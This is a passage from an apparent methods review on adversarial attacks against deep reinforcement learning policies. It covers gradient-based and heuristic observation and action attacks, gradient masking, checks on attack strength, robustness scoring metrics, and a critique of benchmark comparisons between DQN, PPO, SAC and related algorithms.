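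Qiaoben and colleagues' own method also has two stages. First, they train a deceptive policy to act directly in the environment and earn as little reward as possible. Then, at every step, they search for the false observation that brings the victim's action distribution closest to the deceptive policy's. In their tests on Atari games and simulated robots, this attack gave the lowest return in the vast majority of environments. It is weaker at small budgets because the deceptive policy may choose actions that no permitted observation can induce in the victim.

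The strength of a learned attacker depends on how well it was trained. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) used one method to train attackers against DQN, A2C and PPO policies, capping the number of perturbations at ten and then at five. Using the same method throughout is a sensible start, but an attacker that learns slowly against one victim will make that victim look more robust than it is. Training several attackers per victim and keeping the result that is worst for the victim reduces this risk.

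### Attacks on the action

Researchers have studied action attacks less than observation attacks, according to *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). Liu and colleagues used both heuristic and gradient-based attacks.

The simplest heuristic flips the sign of the action, so a push of 6 newtons to the right becomes 6 newtons to the left. Under a smaller budget b, the attacker replaces the action a with a − b × sign(a), which moves each component towards zero and possibly past it. The attacker needs no parameters or gradients, so this is the same attack on every algorithm.

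The effect of an attack on actions depends on how the controls work. In the lunar landing task used in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), the main engine is off for commands from −1 to 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power for commands above 0. Changing the command from −0.01 to 0.01 turns the engine on at half power, while the much larger change from 0.9 to 0.5 only reduces the power from 95% to 75%. Two policies that land equally well can therefore differ under this attack because one happens to keep its "off" commands close to zero.

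The myopic action-space (MAS) attack uses a gradient. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined it as the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ b, that minimizes the return if the attacker interferes at this step and never again. The attacker computes

a′ = a − η∇R̂(s, a)

one or more times, where R̂ is a stand-in for the return, and then shrinks the total change to fit the budget. Lee and colleagues used the Q-function as R̂ for value-based algorithms. For policy-based ones such as PPO, they used the probability density that the policy gives the action, on the assumption that likely actions are good ones.

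These two stand-ins produce very different attacks. Moving down the gradient of Q leads to actions that the critic scores lower. A normal density peaks at the mean, so moving down its gradient pushes a sampled action further from the mean. With a single action, the direction of the attack therefore depends on the policy's random draw, not on the reward. If the policy runs on its mean action, the gradient is zero and the attack has no effect.

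The attack can still do harm. Tan and colleagues ran it on PPO until the action stopped changing, and with an L1 budget the average reward fell from 2.21 to 0.74. Random pushes of the same size would show how much of that drop the gradient caused. A fairer version would use a newly trained critic for every policy, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the Robust Sarsa critic can serve this purpose without access to the policy's parameters. (A DQN with one output per action has no gradient with respect to the action at all, and there the attacker can simply pick the permitted action with the lowest value.)

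Lee and colleagues' look-ahead version simulates the next H steps in a copy of the environment, computes a change for each, divides a total budget among them, applies the first change and then plans again. With the same total budget, it did significantly more harm than MAS, but it needs a simulator that the attacker can set to the current state. For attackers with less access, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a black-box method that runs a tree search over continuous actions, and *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains an attacker for the action channel.

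### One name, several attacks

MAS is not the only attack that changes with its target. FGSM needs the gradient of the action probabilities, but a DQN policy's probabilities are always 0 or 1, and a small change in the input almost never alters them. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient as if DQN were a stochastic policy with probabilities

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(Q(s,a′)),

which is a softmax with a temperature of 1. They used it only to construct the attack, and the policy itself went on choosing the largest Q-value. For A3C and TRPO, they attacked the probabilities that the policies actually used. The substitute evidently worked, since their DQN policies proved more vulnerable than the others, but the sizes of the losses partly reflect the substitute.

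For continuous actions, the experimenter has to decide which part of the policy's normal distribution to attack. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual PGD attack as an attack on samples. The attacker draws one action from the policy on the true observation. At every step, the attacker draws a new action on the false observation, then changes that observation to increase the squared difference between the two actions. At first, the two means are almost equal, so the difference comes mostly from random sampling. Its sign can change between steps, and when it does, the steps partly cancel.

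Their own attack, DAPGD, compares the whole distributions. It maximizes the Bhattacharyya distance,

J = −ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ) π(a|s)) da,

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It begins with a little random noise, since the gradient is zero at the true state, just as in MAD. (The last line of the printed loop adds the clipped change to the observation that the attack has already altered. It has to be added to the true observation, or the result can exceed the budget.)

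Duan and colleagues tested TRPO policies on three simulated car navigation tasks. On the Circle task, the clean return was 42.1. Fifty steps of PGD lowered it by 0.8, and fifty steps of DAPGD with the same budget lowered it by 8.8. An experimenter who attacked PPO through sampled actions and TD3 through its single deterministic action could find a gap this large between two equally robust policies.

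DAPGD, which uses the Bhattacharyya distance, is closely related to MAD, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the spread of the policy's normal distribution doesn't depend on the state, the distance is exactly a quarter of the divergence, so sign-based steps on either one are identical. Duan and colleagues measured more harm with the Bhattacharyya distance. That difference would have to come from a spread that varies with the observation, an implementation detail, or chance.

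The norm that limits the attack can also differ between algorithms. RoAd-RL (Mohan et al.) uses an L∞ budget for discrete actions and an L2 budget for continuous ones. With eight inputs and no rescaling, an attacker with the same ε can move a DQN policy's observation up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far, in L2 distance, as a SAC policy's.

### When a missing gradient passes for robustness

Gradient masking occurs when a policy withstands a gradient attack only because the gradient is zero or misleading. FGSM perturbs the observation by ε times the sign of the gradient, so when the gradient is zero, the attack leaves the observation unchanged. The policy then keeps its clean return at every budget and looks perfectly robust in a table of results.

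The scale of the rewards can cause this. For the DQN policy whose values were 61 for left and 64 for right, the softmax gives right a probability of 0.95, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values to 6,100 and 6,400 but doesn't change the policy's choices. The softmax probability of left is now about e^(−300), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes. An attacker can avoid the problem by directly reducing the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. Zhang and colleagues use that gap in their robust training of DQN.

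A PPO or A3C policy can also leave a gradient attack with very small gradients if it becomes almost certain of its actions. An entropy bonus discourages that certainty, so it can make a policy easier to attack with FGSM without making it less robust. SAC's actor uses the tanh function to squash its output into a fixed range. Tanh is nearly flat at the ends, so gradients are also small for a policy that often chooses actions near the limits of that range.

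A bad critic has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues attacked a DDPG policy that balances a pole and has a clean return of 1,000. With the same attack budget, the return stayed at 1,000 when the Sarsa critic was trained without the penalty on jumps, but fell to 92 when it was trained with the penalty. The penalty doesn't always help. Against the PPO policy on Humanoid, the critic trained without it reduced the return to 716, compared with 1,036 for the critic trained with it, so it makes sense to run both.

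| Policy | Where the gradient fails | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | greedy choice; softmax with large gaps in Q | attack the gap between Q-values |
| PPO or A2C, discrete actions | nearly certain actions | attack the network's outputs before the softmax |
| PPO, continuous actions | noise in sampled actions; no Q-function | attack the mean or the distribution; train a new critic |
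| TD3, SAC | actions at the limit; flaws in the critic | attack the output before tanh; train a new critic |

For any attack that maximizes the distance from the original action, the attacker also has to start a little away from the true observation.

### Checking that an attack is strong enough

An experimenter usually can't tell how far an attack falls short of the worst case, but some results are possible only if the attack is failing.

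The attacked return should not rise as the budget grows. Every change allowed at ε = 0.05 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so the best attack at the larger budget does at least as much damage. FGSM can do less damage at the larger budget, because it always moves the full distance and may jump over a harmful observation that lies nearer. Reporting the lowest return found at each budget or any smaller one fixes this. A budget that covers the whole range of the readings is also worth testing, because it lets the attacker show the same observation at every step. A policy that still performs well either doesn't need its input or isn't receiving the attack. RoAd-RL reports a PPO policy on a driving task that kept exactly its clean score under every attack and every defence, a result that should be checked this way.

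Giving an attack more steps should not make it weaker. Duan and colleagues found that 50 steps of PGD did less harm than one step of FGSM on all three of their tasks, which suggests that the loss or step size was poor, not that the policy was robust. Zhang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust DQN policies and found no further drop in performance. This is good evidence that the attack had reached its full strength with that loss, though a different loss might do more harm.

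Attacks transferred from another policy should do no more harm than white-box attacks, because an attacker with full access to the victim could also train that other policy and use the same changes. As expected, Huang and colleagues found that attacks were strongest with full access, weaker when transferred from a policy trained with the same algorithm, and weakest when transferred from a policy trained with a different algorithm. If observations designed to fool a PPO policy harm a DQN policy more than the white-box attack on DQN does, a masked gradient is probably weakening the white-box attack.

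A learned attacker should do at least as much harm as a myopic one such as MAD or Robust Sarsa, because it can in principle learn to make the same changes and then improve on them. If a myopic attack gives a lower return, the learned attacker needs more training or different settings. Any gradient-based attack should also beat random-sign noise by a clear margin, especially when the observation has many inputs.

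An attack that passes all these checks still gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. For discrete actions, a program can sometimes prove that no permitted attack changes the action at a given step, by bounding every Q-value over all the permitted observations and checking that the chosen action stays best. But Zhang and colleagues could not prove this for any step of ordinary DQN policies on the Atari games Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, so the method is little help in comparing policies that had no robust training.

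A fair comparison can therefore use different attack code for each algorithm. The experimenter should keep the threat model fixed, adapt the loss to each kind of policy until the checks pass, and score each policy by its lowest return across all the attacks. Each policy should face the same number of attack attempts, because the lowest of forty noisy averages tends to be lower than the lowest of five even if the policies are equally robust. Rerunning the attack that produced the lowest return on new episodes removes most of the effect of luck from the final figure.

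## Scoring and ranking policies

After running the attacks, the experimenter has a return for every combination of policy, attack, budget and episode, and must reduce these to one score per policy to rank the policies. Two reasonable scores can rank different policies first on the same data.

### Attacked return and percentage loss

The simplest score is the average return under attack, but it doesn't show how the episodes differ. A cart policy that always lasts 250 steps has about the same average as one that lasts 500 steps in half its episodes and fails almost at once in the others.

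The return under attack also leaves out anything the reward doesn't measure. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested controllers that have a safety cost as well as a reward. On one simulated drone task, the mean return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, while the cost rose from 8.7 to 256. Total cost can also mislead. On another drone task, a larger budget nearly tripled the cost per step, but 94% of episodes ended early, compared with 4% at the smallest budget, and the shorter episodes limited the total.

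The percentage change in return is the loss under attack divided by the clean return. This makes different tasks easier to compare, but it favours policies that had less return to lose. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PPO policies with several robust training methods and attacked them on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Under the worst attack, the return of a policy trained with Radial fell from 4,054 to 4,028 (0.6%), while the return of one trained with their own method, Advis, fell from 4,781 to 4,111 (14%). The Radial policy has a much smaller percentage loss, but the Advis policy collects more reward both with and without the attacker.

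Percentage losses also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding 1 to every reward changes a fall in return from 2,000 to 1,000 into a fall from 3,000 to 2,000, so a 50% loss becomes 33% although the policy behaves the same. When the clean return is negative, the ratio of attacked to clean return makes a loss look like an improvement. For example, a fall from −100 to −150 gives a ratio of 1.5.

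### Area under the curve

An experimenter who tests several attack budgets can plot return against budget and take the area under the curve (AUC). Dividing this by the area under a flat line at the clean return gives a normalised AUC, which is 1 if the attack has no effect.

The spacing of the budgets determines how much each one counts toward the AUC. With budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, and straight lines between the points, the five returns get weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. A policy that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 scores 0.75. A policy that drops to 74% of its return at the smallest nonzero budget and stays there also scores 0.75. If the real attacker is limited to a budget of 0.01, the first policy is clearly better, but the AUC doesn't show it.

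(Behzadan and Hsu's measures, regret and the number of perturbations an attacker needs, belong with their comparison of algorithms.)

### The worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of results. With 100 episodes and α = 0.05, it is the average return of the worst five episodes. An experimenter can also compute CVaR over attackers, by averaging the returns against the most damaging share α of them.

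Andam and colleagues showed why the ordinary average over attackers is a poor guide. They ran 432 versions of the PA-AD attack, each with different training settings, against five policies. A policy that collapsed against some of these attackers scored higher on both the mean and the median than one that never collapsed. The choice of α also affects the ranking. On the Walker2d robot, their Advis policy beat one trained with SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 (about the worst 47 of 2,328 attackers) and lost to it for larger α.

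That crossover depends partly on which attackers are on the list. Doubling the list by adding badly tuned attackers would leave the worst return unchanged, but the worst 2% would then include about 93 attackers instead of 47, so CVaR would rise. A real attacker who can try many settings will use the best one, so the worst return is the more natural score. CVaR is useful mainly as a steadier estimate, since the single lowest average return may be partly due to bad luck.

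The worst case depends on which attacks the experimenter includes. The table gives the return against the most damaging version of each attack for two of Andam and colleagues' Walker2d policies. (PA-ATLA is a robust training method that uses a learned attacker.)

| Training method | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

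Without Robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA would have won by 3,737 to 2,155. Across the six training methods and three robots, Robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. Robust Sarsa also used the least compute. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) puts the compute for attacking one training method on one robot at 1,382 CPU-hours, of which Robust Sarsa took 172 and PA-AD 935.

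These worst cases show how a policy does against the worst attacker in a fairly typical episode. Each return in the table is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. A policy that fell immediately in one episode out of five could therefore show no loss.

### Scores that need no attack

The certified share of unchanged actions is the fraction of steps at which a program can prove that no permitted observation changes the policy's action. A weak attack can't inflate this score, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack.

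A certified radius gives the same kind of guarantee as a distance. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) derives one for a DQN policy whose action values are averages over random noise added to the observation:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂)].

Q₁ and Q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.8 and 0.6, R is 0.029, so no change with an L2 size below 0.029 can switch the action. The smallest change that switches it may be much larger. The guarantee covers only the averaged policy, not the original DQN.

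Certifying that a policy's actions stay unchanged does not certify its return. A cart policy with 99% of its actions certified can still drop the pole if the other 1% come when the pole is about to tip. A policy that ignores its input scores 100%, however badly it performs. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) addresses the return more directly by deriving a loose radius for a whole episode and breaking it down into a radius for each step.

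Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a score called the Greedy Worst-Case Reward for policies with discrete actions. At each step, a program bounds the value of every action over all the observations an attacker is allowed to produce. It keeps each action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among the actions, and takes the worst of these. Suppose the value of pushing the cart left lies between 59 and 63, and that of pushing right between 62 and 66. The ranges overlap, so an attacker might be able to switch the action, and the program pushes left, the worse of the two. The score is the total reward of an episode played this way.

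Oikarinen and colleagues found that this score is a good estimate of the return under the worst sequence of attacks. It can be too low when loose bounds let the imaginary attacker choose actions that no real observation could produce. It can also be too high, because always taking the action with the lowest value may miss an attack that does less harm now in order to do more later.

### Reading the RoAd-RL results

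RoAd-RL, a library and benchmark that Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, compares DQN, PPO and SAC directly, and its results show how much interpretation a table of scores can leave to the reader. The team used the training software's default settings to train one policy for each algorithm on each task. The tasks were LunarLander, which has 8 readings, and Highway, a driving task with 25. DQN used discrete actions and SAC used continuous ones. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration.

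The benchmark reports 192 configurations: six policies, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings, but the published table has only seven defence settings, including no defence. Each configuration ran at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each budget. The scores below are normalised AUCs without any defence. The training reward is the average over the best 200 consecutive training episodes.

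| Task | Algorithm | Training reward | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway | DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PPO's results on LunarLander and Highway are not evidence of robustness, even though PPO appears to be the most robust algorithm on LunarLander and at least as good as the others on Highway.

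On LunarLander, the PPO policy was weak before any attack. Mohan and colleagues describe it as close to a random baseline and warn against treating its scores as evidence of robustness. Its clean return in the tests was probably well below the 122.5 it earned in training. With one of the defences it scored −16.6, which would mean an average return of about −2,000 if its clean return had been 122.5. By the same arithmetic, DQN's average return with that defence was about −120 and SAC's was about −250. A clean return of 10 or 20 for PPO would fit these figures better. PPO's score of 1.471 would then represent a gain of 5 to 10 points, on a task where DQN and SAC earned over 270 in training.

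On Highway, the PPO policy scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, including defences that add noise or round off the readings. Either the policy doesn't need its input or the altered readings never reached it. RoAd-RL reuses the same episode seeds in every configuration, so a policy whose actions never change would meet the same traffic and earn exactly the same return. Feeding the policy a blank observation and counting how many different actions it takes would help distinguish these explanations. If the policy does ignore its input, Highway would be a poor test of robustness to observation attacks, because the policy still earned more than DQN in training.

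That leaves DQN and SAC on LunarLander. SAC did better under FGSM and DQN did better under PGD, and on the worst of the three attacks DQN leads by 0.793 to 0.590. But the attack budgets differed, because RoAd-RL measures them in L∞ for DQN and in L2 for SAC. At ε = 0.05, DQN's attacker can move all eight readings by 0.05 each, while SAC's can move all eight by only about 0.018 each. The set of observations DQN's attacker can choose from has 63 times the volume of the set for SAC's. On Highway, with 25 readings, the largest perturbation allowed to DQN's attacker is five times as long in L2 as the largest allowed to SAC's.

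This bias favours SAC. DQN's attacker could do everything that SAC's attacker could, so giving SAC's attacker the larger budget could lower SAC's return under the best possible attack but not raise it. The 0.590 is therefore still evidence against SAC, while its 0.967 under FGSM and its scores on Highway are weak evidence in its favour.

DQN's scores have a different problem. Ten steps of PGD did less harm than one step of FGSM. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which studies attacks on image classifiers, lists this pattern as a sign that the iterative attack has got stuck. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to move the observation into a region where the policy acts differently, but that doesn't explain why ten steps did less harm. RoAd-RL's small steps might explain it. Each step is 0.1ε, so if three of the ten go backwards, the reading ends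 up only 0.4ε from its true value. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes left PGD well short of its budget, and derived a step of ε/√T for T steps, or 0.32ε for ten.

A better attack might therefore lower DQN's score below SAC's. The gap between 0.793 and 0.848 could also be chance, as the table gives no intervals. The three seeds are evaluation seeds, since the benchmark Mohan and colleagues published loads one saved policy and runs it on different episodes. The table therefore compares one DQN policy with one SAC policy, which isn't enough to establish how the algorithms compare in general.

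### Defences applied at test time

RoAd-RL also tests defences that need no retraining and alter each observation after the attack, before the policy receives it. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and median smoothing takes the median of the last five. Other defences add Gaussian noise, round each reading to one of 16 levels (feature squeezing) or clip unusual values. A detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean.

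Temporal smoothing did best on LunarLander, where it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On Highway, it cut SAC's score from about 1.00 to between 0.53 and 0.55, although Mohan and colleagues call it consistently strong. Averaging readings over time makes the policy act on slightly old information, which may matter more in traffic.

Some of the defences did more harm than the attacks. Feature squeezing, which rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, lowered DQN's LunarLander score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547. For a reading that runs from −1 to 1, the levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can shift it by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack does. DQN scored between −0.45 and −0.50 when unusual values were clipped, and about −2.02 with the detector. These scores were almost the same whatever the attack, so nearly all of that loss must come from the defences themselves. A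 table that included each defence without an attack would show this directly.

RoAd-RL may also overstate the gains from smoothing, because its attacker doesn't take the defence into account. After three steps, a three-step average no longer weakens an attack that pushes a reading the same way at every step. A defence's score means little unless it has been tested against adaptive attacks, which compute the gradient through the defence. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes such attacks.

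### What a fair ranking needs

The policies being compared should have similar clean returns. Equal training time doesn't ensure this. The four agents in *ARB4WM* had the same training budget and settings, but their average clean scores on one set of tasks ranged from 859 to 943. For LunarLander, an experimenter could tune PPO until it lands about as well as DQN and SAC. Comparing PPO with earlier, weaker versions of DQN and SAC would also match the returns, but nobody would deploy those versions. If the returns can't be matched, the results must include both the clean and attacked returns, and the choice of policy depends on how much weight each deserves.

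Each algorithm also needs the same tuning effort. Default settings may suit one algorithm and task better than another, as PPO's result on LunarLander suggests. Tuning can also inflate the reported score, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. This risk arises in the study of constrained training by Andam and colleagues, who ran the full set of attacks on the policies that survived earlier rounds and reported the one that did best. To avoid it, evaluators can choose the settings with one group of attackers, then train new policies and score them against another group.

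The same goes for tuning the attackers. Andam and colleagues tested 432 PA-AD settings against each of six robust training methods, and the strongest 5% overlapped little from one method to the next. Settings tuned against a PPO policy and reused on a DQN policy could therefore make DQN look more robust than it is. A small search has a similar effect. In their test with Robust Sarsa, random searches of 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid of 432, though larger searches came closer.

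A claim about algorithms requires several training seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote." Running more episodes doesn't help, because 1,000 episodes of one policy are still one draw from the algorithm. If one training run in five produces a fragile policy, three runs will miss the problem 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

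In the earlier example, algorithm A's five seeds gave attacked returns of 480, 470, 460, 450 and 140, and B's gave 370, 360, 350, 340 and 330. The standard error of a mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n training runs. For A this is 65, and a 95% interval based on Student's t-distribution extends from 219 to 581, past the highest possible return of 500. The fragile run, with a return of 140, makes the distribution too lopsided for this method.

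The bootstrap doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of returns. A program draws five returns at random from A's five, with repeats allowed, takes their mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the means runs from about 270 to 470. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, and t-intervals where the data fit their assumptions. The bootstrap needs enough runs, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs. When there are several tasks, the paper recommends resampling the runs within each task separately.

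It also recommends the interquartile mean, because a few unusual runs barely affect it. But those runs may be the ones that matter for robustness. Dropping A's best and worst runs gives a mean of 460, which leaves out the policy that scored 140.

A ranking should be reported with its uncertainty. Bootstrapping both algorithms' runs ranks A first in about 74% of the draws and B first in the rest, so five seeds are too few to establish which has the higher average. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports rankings this way, as the share of 200,000 bootstrap draws in which each algorithm takes each place. It also plots performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, the curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every score threshold. 80% of A's runs and none of B's exceed 400, but all of B's runs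 and only 80% of A's exceed 300.

The more scores a table has, the stricter the significance threshold should be. RoAd-RL's table has 126 scores, so if no attack or defence had any real effect, testing each score at the 5% level would still flag about six by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0004 here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are wrong.

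Finally, all the policies need the same attack budget, in the same norm and unit. DQN and SAC receive the same readings, so using the same norm for both is easy. The unit is easier to get wrong because training software often rescales each reading by the mean and variance it has seen so far. Andam and colleagues' library stores these figures with each trained policy. Suppose the standard deviation of the pole's angular velocity was twice as large during SAC's training as during DQN's. An attack of 0.05 on the rescaled reading would then be twice as large, in radians per second, for SAC. Setting the budget in the sensor's own units and converting it for each policy removes this difference.

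## What published comparisons found

Few published comparisons meet all of these standards. Many test a single policy per algorithm, and several use an attack that suits some algorithms better than others. Even so, DQN did worst in both of the older studies that tested it alongside A2C, A3C, TRPO or PPO. On simulated robots, PPO was mostly more robust than SAC when the attacker tampered with the motors or moved the robot, although SAC and TD3 beat PPO in a large set of simpler attacks.

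### DQN against A2C, A3C, TRPO and PPO

In 2017, Huang and colleagues compared DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All three algorithms used the same network design and took the last four frames of the game as input. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points, kept those that scored at least 80% of the maximum, and attacked at most three of them. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

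FGSM greatly reduced the performance of policies trained with all three algorithms on every game, often with an L∞ budget of just 0.001. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The successful attacks on DQN show that it has a weakness. The resistance of TRPO and A3C is weaker evidence of robustness, because a single gradient step may have missed changes that would have harmed them. The samples were also small. On Seaquest, only one A3C policy scored well enough to be included, so the result for that game could easily reflect one lucky training run.

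*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) produced the same ranking on the cart and pole with a very different test. Behzadan and Hsu trained policies with DQN, A2C and PPO2 (an implementation of PPO), then trained a DQN attacker against each. At every step, the attacker either did nothing or forced the victim to take the action with the lowest estimated value. It lost 1 point per intervention and, at the end of the episode, gained 500 minus the victim's return.

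Behzadan and Hsu call their attack a perturbation of the state, but they assume that the attacker can always make the policy choose the action the attacker wants. Their test is therefore in effect an action attack. It measures how well a policy copes when an attacker forces wrong actions, not how easily false observations mislead it. They score the policy by regret, which is its return without the attack minus its return under attack.

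| Measure | DQN | PPO2 | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions used to ruin an episode | 6.95 | 7.72 | 8.71 |
| Regret after those interventions | 491.15 | 490.47 | 488.16 |
| Regret with five interventions allowed | 462.5 | 268.2 | 224 |

The number of interventions differed little between the algorithms. While the attackers were still training, they averaged 7.13 interventions against DQN, 7.49 against PPO2 and 7.69 against A2C. A regret of 491 means that the pole fell after about nine steps, so the attacker controlled most of the episode.

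With five interventions allowed, the gap is much larger. If the clean return was 500, the DQN policy scored about 38 points under attack, the PPO2 policy 232 and the A2C policy 276. These figures come from the attackers' training, not from a separate test. The attacker could also exceed the limit of five for a penalty of 5 points per extra intervention, which is small compared with the hundreds of points it could gain by ending an episode early.

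The attack also treated DQN differently. Behzadan and Hsu used DQN's own action values to pick the worst action, but had to derive action values for A2C and PPO2 from their estimates of how good each state is. On a task with two actions, the lowest-valued action for DQN is always the one it didn't choose. For A2C and PPO2, the derived values can rank the policy's own choice lowest, and the attacker then pays for an intervention that changes nothing. (The paper's definition of permitted attacks rules this out, but its printed algorithm doesn't.)

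Finally, the policies had different amounts of training: 100,000 steps for DQN, 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO2. All of them could balance the pole, but a policy with more training may recover better from a bad push. The study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the algorithm.

### Five algorithms on five robots

Liu and colleagues first presented a much broader comparison in 2022 and published the full paper in 2024. They trained PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper. They averaged each result over 100 episodes for each of six random seeds, but don't say whether these were training seeds.

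Most of Liu and colleagues' attacks follow simple rules and need no access to the policy. Each rule changes either the observations or the actions. The size of the change is random, proportional to the current value, or proportional to the full range. Its direction matches the sign of each value, opposes it, or is random. Random directions use either one draw for the whole vector or a separate draw for each component. Liu and colleagues scored each attack by the percentage change in return.

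TD3 and SAC were the most robust to these rules at every budget, and larger budgets affected them least. DDPG was the most sensitive overall, but TRPO was the most sensitive when Ant was excluded. PPO was in between. Liu and colleagues suspect that TD3 and SAC benefited from their paired critics, but they didn't test this.

The results were different under gradient attacks. Most algorithms did about equally well under FGSM and PGD, which alter observations, though DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive. Under MAS, which alters actions, SAC's return fell sharply even at small attack budgets, while the other algorithms' returns stayed close to one another. Excluding the Ant environment made little difference to SAC's result.

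Part of this change may come from the attacks themselves. For FGSM and PGD, Liu and colleagues used the gradient of the actor's training loss, which differs between algorithms. For DDPG and TD3, this loss is the negative of the critic's value estimate, so the attack uses information about future reward. PPO's loss compares the new action probabilities with the old ones. The attack may therefore be stronger against DDPG and TD3 than against PPO.

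This explanation doesn't work as well for SAC's collapse under MAS. Liu and colleagues took the gradient of either the action probabilities or a value function. DDPG and TD3 have no action probabilities, so MAS presumably used their critics, yet neither collapsed. If MAS also used SAC's critic, the type of gradient can't explain why only SAC collapsed.

The returns under gradient attacks also went up and down as the budget grew. The best possible attack can't do less harm with a larger budget, so at some budgets the attacks must have missed more damaging changes. PGD did pass one check, because the returns stopped changing noticeably after 25 steps.

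### The crossover near a 50% budget

With the simple rules, whether changing the observations or the actions did more harm depended on the budget. At budgets up to about 50%, changing the observations did as much harm as changing the actions, and more on Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. At larger budgets, the harm from observation attacks levelled off while the harm from action attacks kept growing. On HalfCheetah, the largest drop from observation attacks came between budgets of 0% and 10%, whereas action attacks of up to 5% did little harm.

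Action attacks can keep doing more damage as their budget grows. Under the rule that opposes each action in proportion to its size, a budget of 50% halves the force each motor receives, 100% removes it, and 200% applies the full force in the wrong direction. The effect of observation attacks levels off sooner, because once the readings are so wrong that the policy's actions no longer suit the robot's situation, further errors in the readings make little difference.

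Small action attacks may have done so little because the policy could correct for them on the next step.

The crossover at 50% shows that a test at a single budget can give the wrong impression of which channel matters more. The 50% figure itself is specific to this study. A 10% error in a joint's angle and a 10% error in a motor's force are different kinds of change, and the crossover would have moved if Liu and colleagues had scaled either one differently.

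### How Ant distorts the averages

Attacks that oppose the policy's actions should do the most harm, and they usually did on four of the five robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they raised the return for most algorithms, while pushing the actions further in the direction the policy had chosen was among the most harmful attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because Ant's movement in three dimensions is more complex and because the trained policies were not optimal.

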